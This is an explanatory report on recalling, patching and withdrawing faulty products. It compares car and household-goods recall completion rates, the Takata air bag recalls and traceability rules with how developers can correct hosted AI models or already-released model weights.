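# Recalling and patching products after release: physical goods, hosted software and released AI model weights

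## What does it mean to recall, patch or withdraw a product?

Companies often learn of a fault in a product only after people have begun to use it. They can then recall the product, patch it or stop supplying it. A public authority usually oversees this work when safety is at stake. The United States had 982 vehicle safety recalls in 2025, covering more than 30 million vehicles, according to *Vehicle Safety Recalls* (2026), a handout from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

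Suppose four makers each discover that their product behaves dangerously under a condition nobody tested. The first sells a car brake sensor that misreads in heavy rain. The second sells a laptop program that lets an attacker in when the user opens a malformed file. The third runs an AI model that people use through a website, and the model gives working instructions for a poison if a user words the request oddly. The fourth has published the same model as a file, which people have downloaded to their own computers. Even if all four have a fix ready, whether a better sensor, corrected code or a retrained model, they differ in whether they can get it to the copies already in use.

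### Recall, withdrawal, patch and rollback

A recall is an action to get a product that is already in users' hands returned, repaired, replaced, refunded or disabled. The remedy is the repair, replacement, refund or software update provided for each unit. The European Commission's *Recall process from A to Z* (2021), a guide for companies and national authorities, defines a recall more narrowly, as any measure aimed at the return of a dangerous product from its users, and treats technical repair as a separate corrective action. *Policy guidance on maximising product recall effectiveness* (Burdon and Gupta, 2020), prepared for the OECD, defines it more widely, as corrective action that includes a notice to consumers, and lists remote software fixes and remote switch-off among the tools of a recall. Legal definitions differ from both. The wide sense is better for comparing goods with software,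 since the maker of a connected heater may be able to make it safe without getting it back.

A withdrawal ends further supply of a product or access to a service, so its effect on existing users varies. If a company withdraws a toaster, shops stop selling it but people who already own one can keep using it, whereas if a company withdraws an online service, nobody can use it any more.

A patch is a change to software already in use that corrects a fault. It commonly arrives through an update channel, a connection that lets a maker change software on machines it does not hold. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), from the US standards institute NIST, also counts changes that add new capabilities as patching, but only changes that correct faults are comparable to a recall. A rollback replaces a faulty version with the earlier one, which helps only if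 the earlier version lacks the fault. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a proposal for how AI developers should respond to incidents, therefore allows for withdrawing several past versions of a model at once when it is unclear whether going back one version would solve the problem.

### Weights and hosting

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. The output depends on a very long list of numbers called weights. The developer sets these numbers by training the model on a great many examples, rather than writing them by hand. Anyone who has the weights can copy the model by copying a file, and can run it with a suitable computer and some ordinary software.

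A developer can keep that file to itself. A hosted model runs on machines that its operator controls, and users reach it through a web page or an API (an interface by which other programs send requests and receive answers) without having access to the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. According to NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, publishing the weights lets people alter the model beyond what the developer had in mind, and the developer can no longer see or control what users do with it. Users can also run the model on their own machines without sending their data to anyone, which benefits a hospital or a bank but is also why the developer can't see how they use it.

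Altering a model is much cheaper than training one from scratch. Users can train it further on new material, merge it with another model, remove some of its weights or store the weights as less precise numbers. The resulting derivative model may have the same fault as the original but a different name. NTIA also mentions options between hosting a model and publishing its weights, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers, or releasing the model's components in stages so that problems have time to surface.

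### The six steps of a correction

Guides divide this work differently. Souppaya and Scarfone begin with knowing what software an organisation runs and end with checking that the patch stays in place. The European Commission starts with a risk assessment, then moves on to informing authorities, suppliers and consumers. O'Brien and colleagues, borrowing from cybersecurity, divide the work into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Any correction still requires the same six steps. Somebody must detect the fault, decide to act, identify the affected units, reach the people who hold them, apply the remedy and verify that it worked.

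A maker can leave many affected units uncorrected even when no single step goes very badly, because the losses at each step multiply. If a maker identifies 90 percent of the affected units and reaches 80 percent of their holders, and 70 percent of those holders accept the remedy, the maker corrects about half of the units (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504).

The deciding step can be difficult because a fault that poses little risk to each owner can still be serious for the public. The European Commission gives the example of a household appliance with a less than one in a million chance of causing a fatal fire in its lifetime. The risk to any one household is low, but with millions of the appliances sold, somebody will almost certainly die. The identifying step determines the size of the recall, because a maker that cannot tell which batches are faulty may have to recall every unit.

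Control over the steps falls out as follows in the four settings.

| Step | Car part | Program on a laptop | Hosted AI model | Downloaded model file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Maker, owners, regulator | Vendor, users, outside researchers | Developer, which can monitor use; users; the press | Anyone with a copy; the developer cannot monitor use |
| Decide | Maker, or the regulator by order | Vendor on issuing a patch; often the user or an IT department on taking it | Developer | Developer on issuing a new version; each holder on taking it |
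| Identify | Maker | Vendor by version; IT department by machine | Developer | Nobody has a full list |
| Reach | Maker, with addresses from state records | Vendor or IT department | Developer, which already has the model | Developer, by public notice |
| Apply | Dealer, if the owner brings the car | Vendor, IT department or user | Developer | Each holder |
| Verify | Maker reports, regulator checks | Vendor or IT department | Developer | Each holder, for one copy |

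Of the products compared here, cars involve the most parties in a recall. Manufacturers start most recalls before the regulator gets involved, according to NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects And Recalls*, a booklet for vehicle owners, though the agency can order a recall and defend the order in court. The manufacturer must then mail a letter to each registered owner within 60 days of notifying the agency (NHTSA, *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates*, 2026). Dealers, who work independently of the manufacturer, do the repair at no charge to the owner. The repair depends on the owner bringing the car in, which NHTSA has no legal power to require. On average, owners of about a third of recalled vehicles do not get the repair.

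For laptops, the answer depends on whose laptop it is. Souppaya and Scarfone distinguish distribution that the vendor controls, such as from the cloud, from distribution that the user's organisation controls. A home user with automatic updates in effect lets the vendor carry out the middle steps. A company may carry them out itself, because it wants to test the patch first or can restart its machines only in a monthly maintenance slot. Some patches also need the user's cooperation at the end. The same program can therefore take longer to correct on some laptops than on others. Cars don't always fit the first column either. A maker that can update part of a car over the air, meaning by wireless network with no visit to a workshop, treats that part much as a software vendor treats a laptop.

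The developer of a hosted model controls nearly every step. O'Brien and colleagues use the term "deployment correction" for a restriction or shutdown that a developer applies to a model already in use. They suggest that one security team, typically on duty round the clock, should monitor the logs and run the response. Their 2023 work is a proposal, so it is better evidence of what developers could do than of what they have done. Even in their proposal, developers still rely on outsiders to detect some misuse, as in a hypothetical incident where journalists expose it. Developers also have less control when partner companies hold copies of the weights, and O'Brien and colleagues urge them to handle such arrangements with care.

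The same paper excludes open models from its scheme on the grounds that the restrictions would be largely unenforceable there. NTIA writes that developers who publish weights "cannot rescind access" to them. The developer can still take the file off its own site and ask other sites to remove it, which is a withdrawal in the same sense as taking a toaster off sale. It can also offer a corrected version, but only holders who want the correction will take it, and someone looking for poison recipes will keep the old file.

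### Measuring a correction

Three measures allow comparison across these different settings. The first is the share of affected units that the maker has corrected. For recalled goods this is the completion rate, the share of recalled units that have received the remedy, excluding units exported, stolen or scrapped. If a maker recalls 1,000 units and repairs 600, and owners have scrapped 200 of the others, the rate is 600 out of 800, or 75 percent. A completion rate also needs a date, because it rises for years. NHTSA treats a recall as mature only after five quarters of reporting, and a vehicle recall never expires, according to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*.

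The second measure is how long correction takes. Averages mislead if they cover only corrected units, because they leave out the units that are never fixed. Souppaya and Scarfone suggest that organisations report the share patched by a deadline alongside the mean and median times, so that units still unpatched at the deadline are counted too.

The third is whether the correction can itself be undone. A maker wants to be able to roll back a bad fix, but doesn't want anyone to undo a good one. A mechanic who fits a sound brake sensor has little reason to worry that the owner will put the faulty one back. Software fixes are easier to reverse. A user or an attacker can uninstall a patch, and restoring a machine from a backup can return it to its unpatched state, which is why Souppaya and Scarfone want organisations to keep monitoring after the patch is installed. Only the operator can reverse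 a change to a hosted model, but anyone who kept the earlier file of a downloaded model can go back to it in a minute.

Exposure combines the share of units corrected with the time it takes to correct them. It is the sum of *U*(*t*), the number of units still uncorrected on day *t*, over all the days in question, and is measured in unit-days. For example, if 1,000 units are faulty and the count runs for 100 days, a fix that reaches 900 of them after 10 days and never reaches the rest results in 19,000 unit-days of exposure. A fix that reaches all of them after 30 days results in 30,000.

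- Fast but partial: 1,000 × 10 + 100 × 90 = 19,000 unit-days
- Slow but complete: 1,000 × 30 = 30,000 unit-days

At first, the fix that permanently leaves a tenth of the units faulty accumulates fewer unit-days. But the remaining 100 units keep adding 100 unit-days every day, so the two totals are equal on day 210, and after that the slow fix does better. Judging which correction was better therefore requires knowing the period over which the harm can occur, as well as the completion rate and speed of each.

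One weakness of exposure is that it treats all units alike. Souppaya and Scarfone make this criticism of simple patching statistics: knowing that a tenth of an organisation's machines lack a patch is of little use without knowing which tenth. The objection is stronger for AI models, where one holder with bad intentions may matter more than thousands who never ask the dangerous question. Cars also wear out, so even a failed recall ends when the last faulty car is scrapped, whereas a file does not wear out and its holders can copy it, so *U*(*t*) can rise after the developer has announced the fault. People do abandon old models for better ones, which tends to lower *U*(*t*), but that is their choice and not part of the correction.

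### Control after release

This suggests a testable claim that how well a maker can correct a product depends on how much control it kept after release. That control varies across software. The developer of a hosted model keeps full control, the vendor of an installed program shares it with the user, and the developer of downloaded weights has none. The claim predicts that hosted models do best on share and time, installed software comes somewhere behind, and released weights do worst on every measure.

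A recall can succeed for many products that the maker no longer controls. Car makers have no control over vehicles they sold years ago, yet about two thirds of recalled cars are repaired. A list of owners' addresses, a free repair and the owner's wish to avoid a crash can evidently make up for some of the missing control. Developers have no such list for downloaded model weights, and the holders who worry them most are the least likely to want a fix. Control also carries risks. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike used a working update channel to send a faulty update to millions of computers.

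## How many recalled goods are repaired or returned?

In the United States, between 60% and 70% of recalled cars are repaired within about fifteen months. Toys, heaters and other household goods seem much less likely to be repaired or returned once they have reached people's homes, though the data on them are poor.

### How NHTSA counts repairs

The numbers for cars come from quarterly reports that manufacturers file with NHTSA. To get the completion rate, the agency divides the number of vehicles remedied by the number recalled minus those exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable. NHTSA counts a vehicle as remedied if a dealer inspected it and found that it needed no repair, according to the agency's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025). The agency normally uses the fifth quarterly report even when later ones exist, because some manufacturers report for much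 longer than others and their recalls would otherwise look better than they are.

NHTSA averages repair rates across recalls by giving each vehicle equal weight. In its example, Fiat Chrysler (FCA) had two recalls in 2020, repairing all of roughly 700 vehicles in one and 86 percent of roughly 3,000 in the other. Together, that is about 3,280 repairs for 3,700 vehicles, or 89 percent, whereas a plain average of the two rates would be 93 percent. The choice of method matters because recalls vary so much in size. More than a quarter of those in NHTSA's data covered fewer than 600 vehicles, while the largest covered over 5 million, so a few huge recalls can pull the weighted average up or down.

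On this measure, the major makers had remedied 61 percent of the vehicles they recalled between 2010 and 2022. Annual rates ranged from 52 percent for 2015 recalls to 69 percent for 2022 recalls. In April 2026 NHTSA published a higher average of 65.8 percent for recalls begun between 2012 and 2022. The higher figure doesn't necessarily reflect an improvement, because it excludes 2010 and 2011 and covers vehicle recalls in general, rather than only those of the major makers of cars and light trucks. In *Vehicle Safety* (2024), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported a rate of 69 percent for passenger vehicles recalled in 2018.

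The share of recalled cars that are repaired varies more between makers than between years. For recalls from 2018 to 2022, Subaru's average was above 80 percent and BMW's was 49 percent. NHTSA warns against treating these averages as a ranking, because the makers recalled cars of different ages for different faults, and some more often had to announce a recall before they had a remedy.

### Why some recalls do better than others

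Makers must meet the 60-day deadline for writing to owners even if the new part isn't ready. In that case, owners get a letter describing the danger and a later one offering the repair. Recalls reach about 80 percent completion when the remedy is available within 60 days and about 50 percent when it takes a year.

NHTSA suspects that some owners become frustrated or lose interest when they find that no repair is available. That is plausible, but the 80 and 50 percent figures are raw averages, and recalls with late remedies may differ from the rest in other ways. The Takata air bag recalls, for example, involved both scarce parts and old cars, and old cars have low completion rates anyway. NHTSA's statistical model predicts a recall's completion rate from the delay, the age of the oldest vehicle and the manufacturer. Its predictions are within ten percentage points of the true rate for only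 61 percent of recalls, so much must depend on factors NHTSA has no data on, such as owners' incomes or how dangerous they think the fault is.

Vehicle age is the strongest influence on repair rates that NHTSA has found. In recalls where no vehicle is more than three years old, about 84 percent of vehicles are repaired. Owners take new cars to the dealer for servicing and warranty work, and the dealer can do the recall repair during the same visit. Older cars have often been resold, so the manufacturer is less likely to have the current owner's address. Their owners also visit franchised dealers less often.

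One table in the 2025 report contradicts NHTSA's own text and its breakdown by model year, which both show repair rates falling with age. The table groups the recalls of 2018 to 2022 by the age of the oldest vehicle and gives rates of 84.1 percent for up to three years, 34.2 percent for four to nine years and 62.6 percent for ten years or more. If the table were right, vehicles in the oldest group would be almost twice as likely to be repaired as those in the middle group.

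The most likely explanation is that someone swapped the labels of the table's last two rows. For 2018 recalls, the table lists a rate of 40.4 percent for vehicles four to nine years old and 65.7 percent for those ten years or older. But the rates for model years 2009 to 2013, which belong in the four-to-nine-year group, all lie between 55 and 70 percent, which fits the 65.7 percent figure much better. The model-year figures are therefore more reliable, and some of them are below.

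| Oldest model year in the recall | Recalled in 2018 | Recalled in 2020 | Recalled in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 74.6% | 71.8% | 42.1% |
| 2017 | 85.5% | 72.3% | 72.8% |
| 2019 | 92.2% | 84.8% | 80.1% |
| 2021 | – | 93.8% | 78.7% |
| 2023 | – | – | 84.9% |

The real gap between old and new cars is probably wider than this. More than half of the recalls cover several model years, and NHTSA files each of those under the oldest year, so a recall listed under 2015 may cover mostly newer cars.

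The repair is free, but owners have to give up time and do without the car. In a 2018 survey by the independent monitor of the Takata recalls, which NHTSA cites, 40 percent of owners gave inconvenience as their main reason for not dealing with a recall, and only half were willing to travel as far as ten miles for the repair. People don't always know why they put things off, so these answers deserve some caution, but the result of a trial at a vehicle auction house was consistent with them. The cars were already on site and no owner had to do without one, and about 90 percent of those with open recalls were repaired. The trial also removed the problem of finding the cars, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

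GAO reached similar conclusions from published studies and interviews with 27 organisations. Besides convenience, parts and age, it lists whether owners know about the recall and how serious they think the danger is as factors. NHTSA officials told GAO that recalls done by wireless software update have very high completion rates because owners have little to do.

### The Takata air bags

The recall of air bags made by the supplier Takata faced many obstacles. The fault lies in the inflator, which fills the bag in a crash. After years of heat and humidity, it can explode with too much force and send shrapnel into the car. NHTSA's *Consumer Alert* of February 2026 reports that makers have recalled more than 67 million of these air bags in the United States, and lists 28 confirmed deaths and at least 400 reported injuries. Some of the cars were up to 20 years old when the recalls began. There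 were also far too few replacement parts, so NHTSA set a schedule that gave priority to the cars at greatest risk, judged by age and climate.

Progress was slow at first. Insurance Journal (2017), citing the monitor's figures, reported that 20 million of the 31.5 million affected vehicles still had a faulty inflator in September 2017, so only 36 percent had been repaired. NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021) reports that by January 2021 makers had repaired or "otherwise accounted for" about 50 million of 67 million inflators, or 75 percent. In January 2024 GAO put the completion rate at almost 80 percent. The three figures measure slightly different things, but the improvement is too large to be explained by those differences.

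Reaching 80 percent took unusual effort. Makers contacted owners at least monthly by letter, phone, email and social media, and offered towing, loan cars and repairs at home. NHTSA had ordered much of this, and it doesn't require the same in ordinary recalls. The 80 percent therefore indicates what makers can achieve with old cars when a regulator pushes them hard, which is well above their usual rate.

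Some carmakers did far worse than others. According to NHTSA, Mercedes-Benz had remedied 12.2 percent of the vehicles in its Takata recalls by the fifth quarter, compared with 70.2 percent in its other recalls. Honda's gap was much smaller, which suggests that old cars and scarce parts alone don't determine how many vehicles are remedied.

Estimates of how many faulty air bags remain differ widely. CARFAX, a company that sells vehicle histories, counted 6.4 million unrepaired US vehicles in May 2024 (CollisionWeek, 2024). By 2026 its count had fallen to just over 4.8 million, out of more than 40 million recalled, according to CarDealershipGuy News. But Michigan Public (2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, about 98 percent of the vehicles have been repaired, which would leave well under a million.

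The 4.8 million and 98 percent figures can't both be right if they count the same vehicles. Part of the gap may come from how cars that makers cannot trace are counted. NHTSA's April 2026 report notes that up to 30 percent of vehicles in the Takata recalls were eventually classified as unreachable, and leaving those out makes any repair rate look much better. The 4.8 million figure is a private company's estimate, but it is the latest overall count of vehicles, and there is no obvious reason to prefer the 98 percent.

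New recalls also keep adding to the total. Potter reports in *Honda And Toyota Recall 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Risk* that the two carmakers recalled about 1.12 million more US vehicles in November 2026, with free replacements planned into 2027.

In France this growth has lowered the completion rate. Makers had repaired just over 1.7 million vehicles there by June 2026 and had about 1.3 million still to do, according to transport ministry figures in Caradisiac's *Airbags Takata*. That is 57 percent of the current total, but it would be 74 percent of the 2.3 million vehicles in the original French recall. A completion rate can therefore fall while repairs continue, if more cars are found to be faulty.

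Even among French drivers who were told of the danger in person at a vehicle inspection, fewer than 23 percent had the air bag replaced within 45 days, although the job takes about an hour. Some owners had to wait weeks for an appointment, which may partly explain the low rate. The French government has since required a second inspection for the most dangerous cars. In the United States, the trustee of a Takata compensation fund asked officials in 56 states and territories on 1 December 2026 to require the repair when owners register, inspect or sell a car, according to EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion*.

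The completion rate also understates the danger that remains from Takata inflators, because it counts a 2005 car in Florida the same as a 2014 car in Michigan. A faulty inflator becomes more dangerous with age, while its owner becomes less likely to respond to a recall. NHTSA puts the average model year of the unrepaired cars at 2007, and about 40 percent of those that CARFAX counted in 2024 were in the hot, humid states where the risk is highest.

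### Household goods

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees recalls of most other household products in the United States. It tracks the correction rate, which is the share of recalled units that the firm has refunded, replaced or repaired. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) gives an overall rate of 65 percent for 865 cases that CPSC closed in fiscal years 2014 to 2016.

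That sounds similar to the figure for cars, but it includes stock that never reached a buyer. Suppose a firm recalls 1,000 heaters, of which 600 are still in warehouses and shops. It pulls all 600 and corrects 50 of the 400 that were sold. Its correction rate is 65 percent overall, but only one in eight for the heaters in people's homes.

The correction rate for consumers alone is the one to compare with the rate for cars. People often quote about 6 percent, from data that CPSC presented at its 2017 workshop, but Williams's written account doesn't include the number. With an overall rate of 65 percent, a consumer rate of 6 percent is arithmetically possible only if at least 63 percent of all recalled units were still with makers, distributors and shops. The 6 percent is therefore best treated as a rough indication.

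Kids In Danger, a group that campaigns for safer children's products, arrived at a higher figure. It requested companies' recall reports under freedom of information law and found that they had successfully recalled 22 percent of the affected children's products held by consumers. For recalls in 2022, only 36 percent of the reports it received were good enough to analyse. US product safety law also lets companies block the release of such data, and those that did had, on average, more reported incidents and larger recalls than the others. The 22 percent therefore leaves out many of the most important recalls, and it could be too high or too low for children's products as a whole.

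Even so, both figures are far below the rate for cars. This must be partly because makers of household goods seldom know who bought them. Williams reports that recalls were most effective when firms contacted buyers directly. Similarly, NHTSA finds that child seats, tyres and other equipment have lower completion rates than whole vehicles because their owners are harder to reach. Price probably matters too, since few people will post back a cheap toy for a refund, even if they believe the warning.

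### Problems with the measure

Some people who don't use a recall remedy will have thrown the product away. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020) gives the example of a toy from a fast-food meal. A parent who reads the notice and throws the toy away has achieved the recall's purpose, but CPSC counts this as a failure because nobody used the firm's remedy. Unlike NHTSA, which subtracts scrapped cars from the total, CPSC doesn't subtract discarded goods, so products that broke and were thrown away years before the recall also count as failures.

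Low correction rates for household goods therefore overstate the number of dangerous products still in use, and nobody knows by how much. But some of the missing products could still be dangerous. An unreturned baby swing may be in landfill, stored in an attic for the next baby, or on sale second-hand, and Kids In Danger points out that nobody can tell which.

For cars, the reported completion rate can instead be too high. NHTSA cannot verify the number of repairs that makers report, nor the number of vehicles they deduct as scrapped, stolen or exported. Suppose a maker recalls 1,000 cars, repairs 600 and deducts 300. Its completion rate is 600 out of 700, or 86 percent. If half of those 300 are still on the road, the true rate is 600 out of 850, or 71 percent. An error of that size is plausible, since one organisation that NHTSA consulted found that as many as half of certain vehicles in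 transit were wrongly labelled "unreachable".

CPSC has even less information. Firms are supposed to report their progress every month, but GAO found that a quarter of them sent in fewer than half of the required reports for recalls closed between February 2016 and May 2020. CPSC also makes spot checks, each a single shop visit, a call or email to a consumer, or a look online. It averaged fewer than nine checks per recall, while the average voluntary recall in fiscal year 2019 covered about 77,000 units.

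More broadly, GAO objected to relying on a single measure. It recommended that CPSC add others, such as how many buyers a firm had contacted directly or how many people had responded to a recall post on social media. CPSC generally agreed. These measures would help in judging a firm's effort, but they are even less direct measures of safety than the correction rate, since someone can respond to a post and keep the product. At the 2017 workshop, some participants suggested looking at incident rates. Counting injuries is a more direct way to measure whether a recall prevents harm, but many faults injure very few people, and a fall from two injuries in one year to none in the next may be luck.

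Neither agency's rate is weighted by how serious the fault is. NHTSA doesn't grade recalls by danger, so a car with a misprinted tyre-pressure label counts for as much as one with an exploding air bag. Owners may reasonably ignore the label recall, so a maker with many trivial recalls could have a poor completion rate but few dangerous cars on the road.

Completion rates are also hard to interpret for food and medicines, because people use them up. Suppose a company sells 1,000 bags of salad contaminated with a dangerous bacterium, and customers eat 100 bags a day. The company discovers the fault after eight days, when 200 bags are left, and gets 120 of them back. Subtracting the eaten bags from the total, as NHTSA does with scrapped cars, gives a completion rate of 60 percent; otherwise the rate is 12 percent. Neither figure is much use for judging the harm, which comes mostly from the 800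 bags already eaten. If the company had found the fault after four days, 600 bags would have been left, and an equally good response would have recovered 360. The completion rate after subtraction would still be 60 percent, although the recall would have kept three times as many contaminated bags from being eaten.

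## How does a maker find the goods it has to recall?

To recall a product, a maker has to know which units are faulty and who has them now. Production records can identify the faulty units, and sales and registration records can show who has them. Traceability requires both kinds of records, and many firms have only one. A toaster maker may know from the serial number when it built each toaster but not who bought it, because shops handled the sales. A supermarket with loyalty cards knows who bought spinach on Tuesday but usually not which farm grew it.

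### Identifying the faulty units

A serial number identifies a single unit, and a lot code identifies a batch that a firm made or packed together. Every modern car has a unique 17-character vehicle identification number (VIN). These numbers are of little use unless the maker also kept production records, such as which supplier's sensors went into which cars.

Suppose a factory makes a million jars of peanut butter a year, 4,000 on each of 250 working days. One day in March, the roaster runs too cool to kill salmonella. If the lot code on each jar shows the day of production and the factory logged the roaster's temperature, the factory can recall only that day's 4,000 jars. If the code shows only the month, it has to recall all of March's jars, about 84,000. If the jars have no code, or if nobody logged the temperature and the factory can't tell which day went wrong, it has to recall the whole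 million, of which 996,000 are harmless. At $5 a jar, refunding the recalled jars would cost $20,000, $420,000 or $5 million.

Poor records further along the supply chain also widen the search. If the distributor noted where it sent the March lot, perhaps ten shops need to check their shelves. Otherwise, all 500 shops it supplies need to check.

### From a VIN to a letter

Car makers in the United States have better records of their customers than most firms, because owners must register their cars with the state. The maker first works out which vehicle identification numbers are affected. Most makers then buy the owners' names and addresses from data aggregators, which collect registration records from state motor vehicle departments and put them into a common format. Dealers may add phone numbers and email addresses. Finally, the maker sends each owner a first-class letter.

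NHTSA's April 2026 study found that errors can enter at every stage. Some states collect several addresses and an email address for each owner, while others collect only one postal address. An aggregator may have an old address from the motor vehicle department and a newer one from a toll road authority, and its software may be unable to determine which to use. First-class mail also doesn't confirm delivery, so the maker learns that a letter didn't arrive only if the post office returns it.

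The main problem is outdated owner data. Each year, up to 30 percent of unrepaired vehicles in older recalls change owner or address. If 30 percent of addresses became wrong every year and nobody updated the list, 49 percent would be right after two years (0.7 × 0.7) and 34 percent after three. Most makers don't routinely look for new owners during a recall, although NHTSA finds that telling new owners promptly improves completion rates.

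Two checks on the data suggest that such losses are realistic. The independent monitor of the Takata air bag recalls reported that one maker found about 45 percent of owners with open recalls might not have been getting their notices. In a pilot study, canvassers went door to door and found that nearly half of the registration data was wrong, mostly because owners had sold the car or moved. Neither figure applies to recalls in general. The Takata recalls, for example, involved many old cars.

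Owners may not act on a recall letter even if it reaches them. In interviews with the monitor's researchers, some owners who had received several Takata notices could not remember any of them. Others suspected a scam or a sales pitch, particularly if the letter looked like a mass mailing.

Some carmakers now avoid the address problem by showing the recall notice on the car's own screen, where it reaches whoever is driving, however often the car has changed hands. In a typical system, the message appears when the driver starts the car and returns every seven days until the driver dismisses it. If the car still hasn't been repaired after 90 days, the messages start again. So far the feature is mostly available on new cars, whose owners are the easiest to find, so most of the benefit should come as those cars age.

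### Food, medicines and medical devices

Food investigators often have to work backwards, because they start with sick people and don't yet know which product made them ill. The Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration's Food Traceability Rule* (2026) describes a simulated outbreak in which people fell ill after eating food from two restaurants and a grocery store. The three businesses had 15 direct and indirect suppliers between them. Investigators followed each firm's records back through distributors and packers until they found one grower that had supplied all three. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has investigated more than 50 real outbreaks since 2024, and in at least ten of them nobody has identified the contaminated food.

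US law has long required many food firms to record where each product came from and where it went next ("one step forward and one step back"). Farms and restaurants were exempt. In pilot projects that the FDA commissioned, these records were not always enough to connect shops to a common supplier, partly because firms used different terms and kept different information.

FDA's Food Traceability Rule of 2022 is meant to make it easier to trace foods that often cause outbreaks, including leafy greens, soft cheeses, eggs and nut butters. The firm that first packs the food gives it a lot code, and the firms that ship or receive it must keep that code in their records. A firm that processes or repacks the food assigns a new code and records its link to the old one. During an outbreak, firms must normally give FDA a sortable spreadsheet of the relevant records within 24 hours of a request. According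 to FDA's *FSMA Final Rule on Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods*, the required shipping records do not cover sales to consumers. The rule can therefore help a shop find contaminated lettuce on its shelves, but customers who have already taken it home must hear about the recall and check for the lettuce themselves.

The rule is not yet being enforced. Firms originally had to comply by 20 January 2026. In August 2025, FDA's *Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* (2025) proposed delaying that date by 30 months, and Congress then barred the agency from enforcing the rule before 20 July 2028. FDA said one reason for the delay was that even well-prepared firms depend on accurate data from suppliers and customers who may not be ready. If one firm loses the lot code, the firms after it can't pass it on. FDA also hasn't finished its own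 system for receiving and analysing the data, which it now expects to complete by July 2028.

Medicines have more precise identifiers. Under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013, most packages of prescription drugs in the United States carry a serial number as well as a lot number and expiry date, and the firms that trade them must exchange this information electronically. FDA staggered the deadlines for the law's final stage, giving manufacturers until May 2025, wholesalers until August 2025, large pharmacies until November 2025 and the smallest pharmacies until 27 November 2026. The tracing ends at the pharmacy, which usually knows which patients received a drug but not which package each of them got.

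Medical devices carry a unique device identifier, which FDA phased in from 2014, starting with the riskiest devices. One part identifies the model, and another can give the lot or serial number. The identifier doesn't show who has the device, so it is little use in a recall unless the hospital records it in the patient's notes. FDA can also order makers of certain implants and life-supporting devices to keep track of the patients who have them.

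For most household goods, nothing like this exists after the sale. The maker may put a registration card in the box, but few buyers return the cards for ordinary products. An office furniture maker told a 2003 meeting that about 9 percent of its original buyers had used the card, according to CPSC's *Recall Notification Technology* (2012).

The rules in the United States differ in how precisely they identify a unit and in how far they follow it.

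| Goods | What the number identifies | Last holder in the records | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | One car | Registered owner | In force |
| Foods on FDA's list | One lot | Shop or restaurant | No enforcement before 20 July 2028 |
| Prescription drugs | One package | Pharmacy | Smallest pharmacies last, in November 2026 |
| Medical devices | Model, and often a lot or single device | Usually a hospital or shop; the patient for some devices | Phased in from 2014 |
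| Child car seats | Model and production date | Buyer, if the buyer registers | Cards compulsory since 1993 |

### Does contacting owners directly work?

Williams's finding that direct contact works best for household goods rests on a comparison in CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts* (2018). Consumers had about 50 percent of units corrected when a firm could contact all or nearly all buyers by post, email or phone, but 6 percent when it relied on a press release. The average for all recalls is also roughly 6 percent, so recalls with such direct notice can have covered very few of the units.

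This comparison almost certainly exaggerates the effect of the notice itself. Firms that know all their customers are more likely to sell expensive or important products, and people respond better to recalls of those products anyway. In the same data, correction rates rose from 4 percent for products under $20 to 32 percent for those costing $10,000 or more. Two recalls with very high rates covered transmitters used to call for help in an emergency. The firms had their customers' contact details, but the customers also had an obvious reason to want a working transmitter. CPSC also looked only at closed cases, and Nancy Cowles of Kids In Danger pointed out at the workshop that recalls with a poor response may stay open longer.

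Child car seats provide better evidence because a rule changed how many buyers registered. From 1993, makers had to include a postage-paid registration form with every new seat. Registration rose from 3 percent to an average of 27 percent in 1996 to 2000, and the repair rate for recalled seats rose from 13.8 to 21.5 percent. If registration caused the whole increase, every three extra registrations led to about one extra repair. Other things may also have changed during those years, since this is a before-and-after comparison, but an effect of this size is more believable than the jump from 6 to 50 percent.

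The results for cars are harder to interpret. NHTSA reports that letters from state motor vehicle departments produced repair rates two to three times higher than makers' notices alone. In Virginia, a toll road operator emailed about 37,000 account holders with open Takata recalls, and the completion rate was eight to ten times higher than with other methods. One maker got a completion rate 350 percent higher than usual by sending notices jointly with an insurer.

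NHTSA doesn't give the rates these multiples started from. If an ordinary letter gets 1 percent of owners to act, a tenfold improvement still leaves 90 percent of the cars unrepaired. The trials also changed both who sent the message and where it went, and owners may trust a state agency more than a car maker. The results of a grant programme are more useful. Four states notified owners of 9.5 million open recalls, and owners had nearly 2 million of them, about a fifth, repaired while the programmes ran, though some of those owners would have gone to the dealer anyway. NHTSA acknowledges that the field lacks peer-reviewed research that could separate cause from correlation.

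Public announcements still matter, partly because the first buyer may no longer have the product. CPSC staff looked at 32 recalls of cribs and strollers from 2010 and 2011, covering more than 13 million units. They cite estimates that families hand down or buy second-hand about 37 percent of cribs and 27 percent of strollers, so even a complete list of original buyers would miss many current users. The firms tried to contact only about 467,000 customers directly, under 4 percent of the number sold. Yet 15 firms that reported sending no direct notices received more than 450,000 enquiries from people who must have heard about the recalls in some other way.

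### What tracing costs

Insurers, toll authorities and repair shops often have newer addresses for vehicle owners than the state does, and independent repair shops regularly see about 90 percent of vehicles. But NHTSA notes that such data are expensive and can be unreliable, and many makers don't use them, since the law requires only addresses that are "reasonably ascertainable". Visiting owners door to door costs even more than buying this data.

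In the food industry, tracing products would burden small firms heavily for little benefit. The FDA estimated that 63 percent of produce farms account for only 1 percent of the sales that its traceability rule covers, and it exempted those farms. The rule still applies to more than 323,000 US businesses. Better tracing would have avoided some, but not all, of the cost of an *E. coli* outbreak in romaine lettuce that began in November 2018. Researchers put that cost at $276 million to $343 million, according to the Congressional Research Service.

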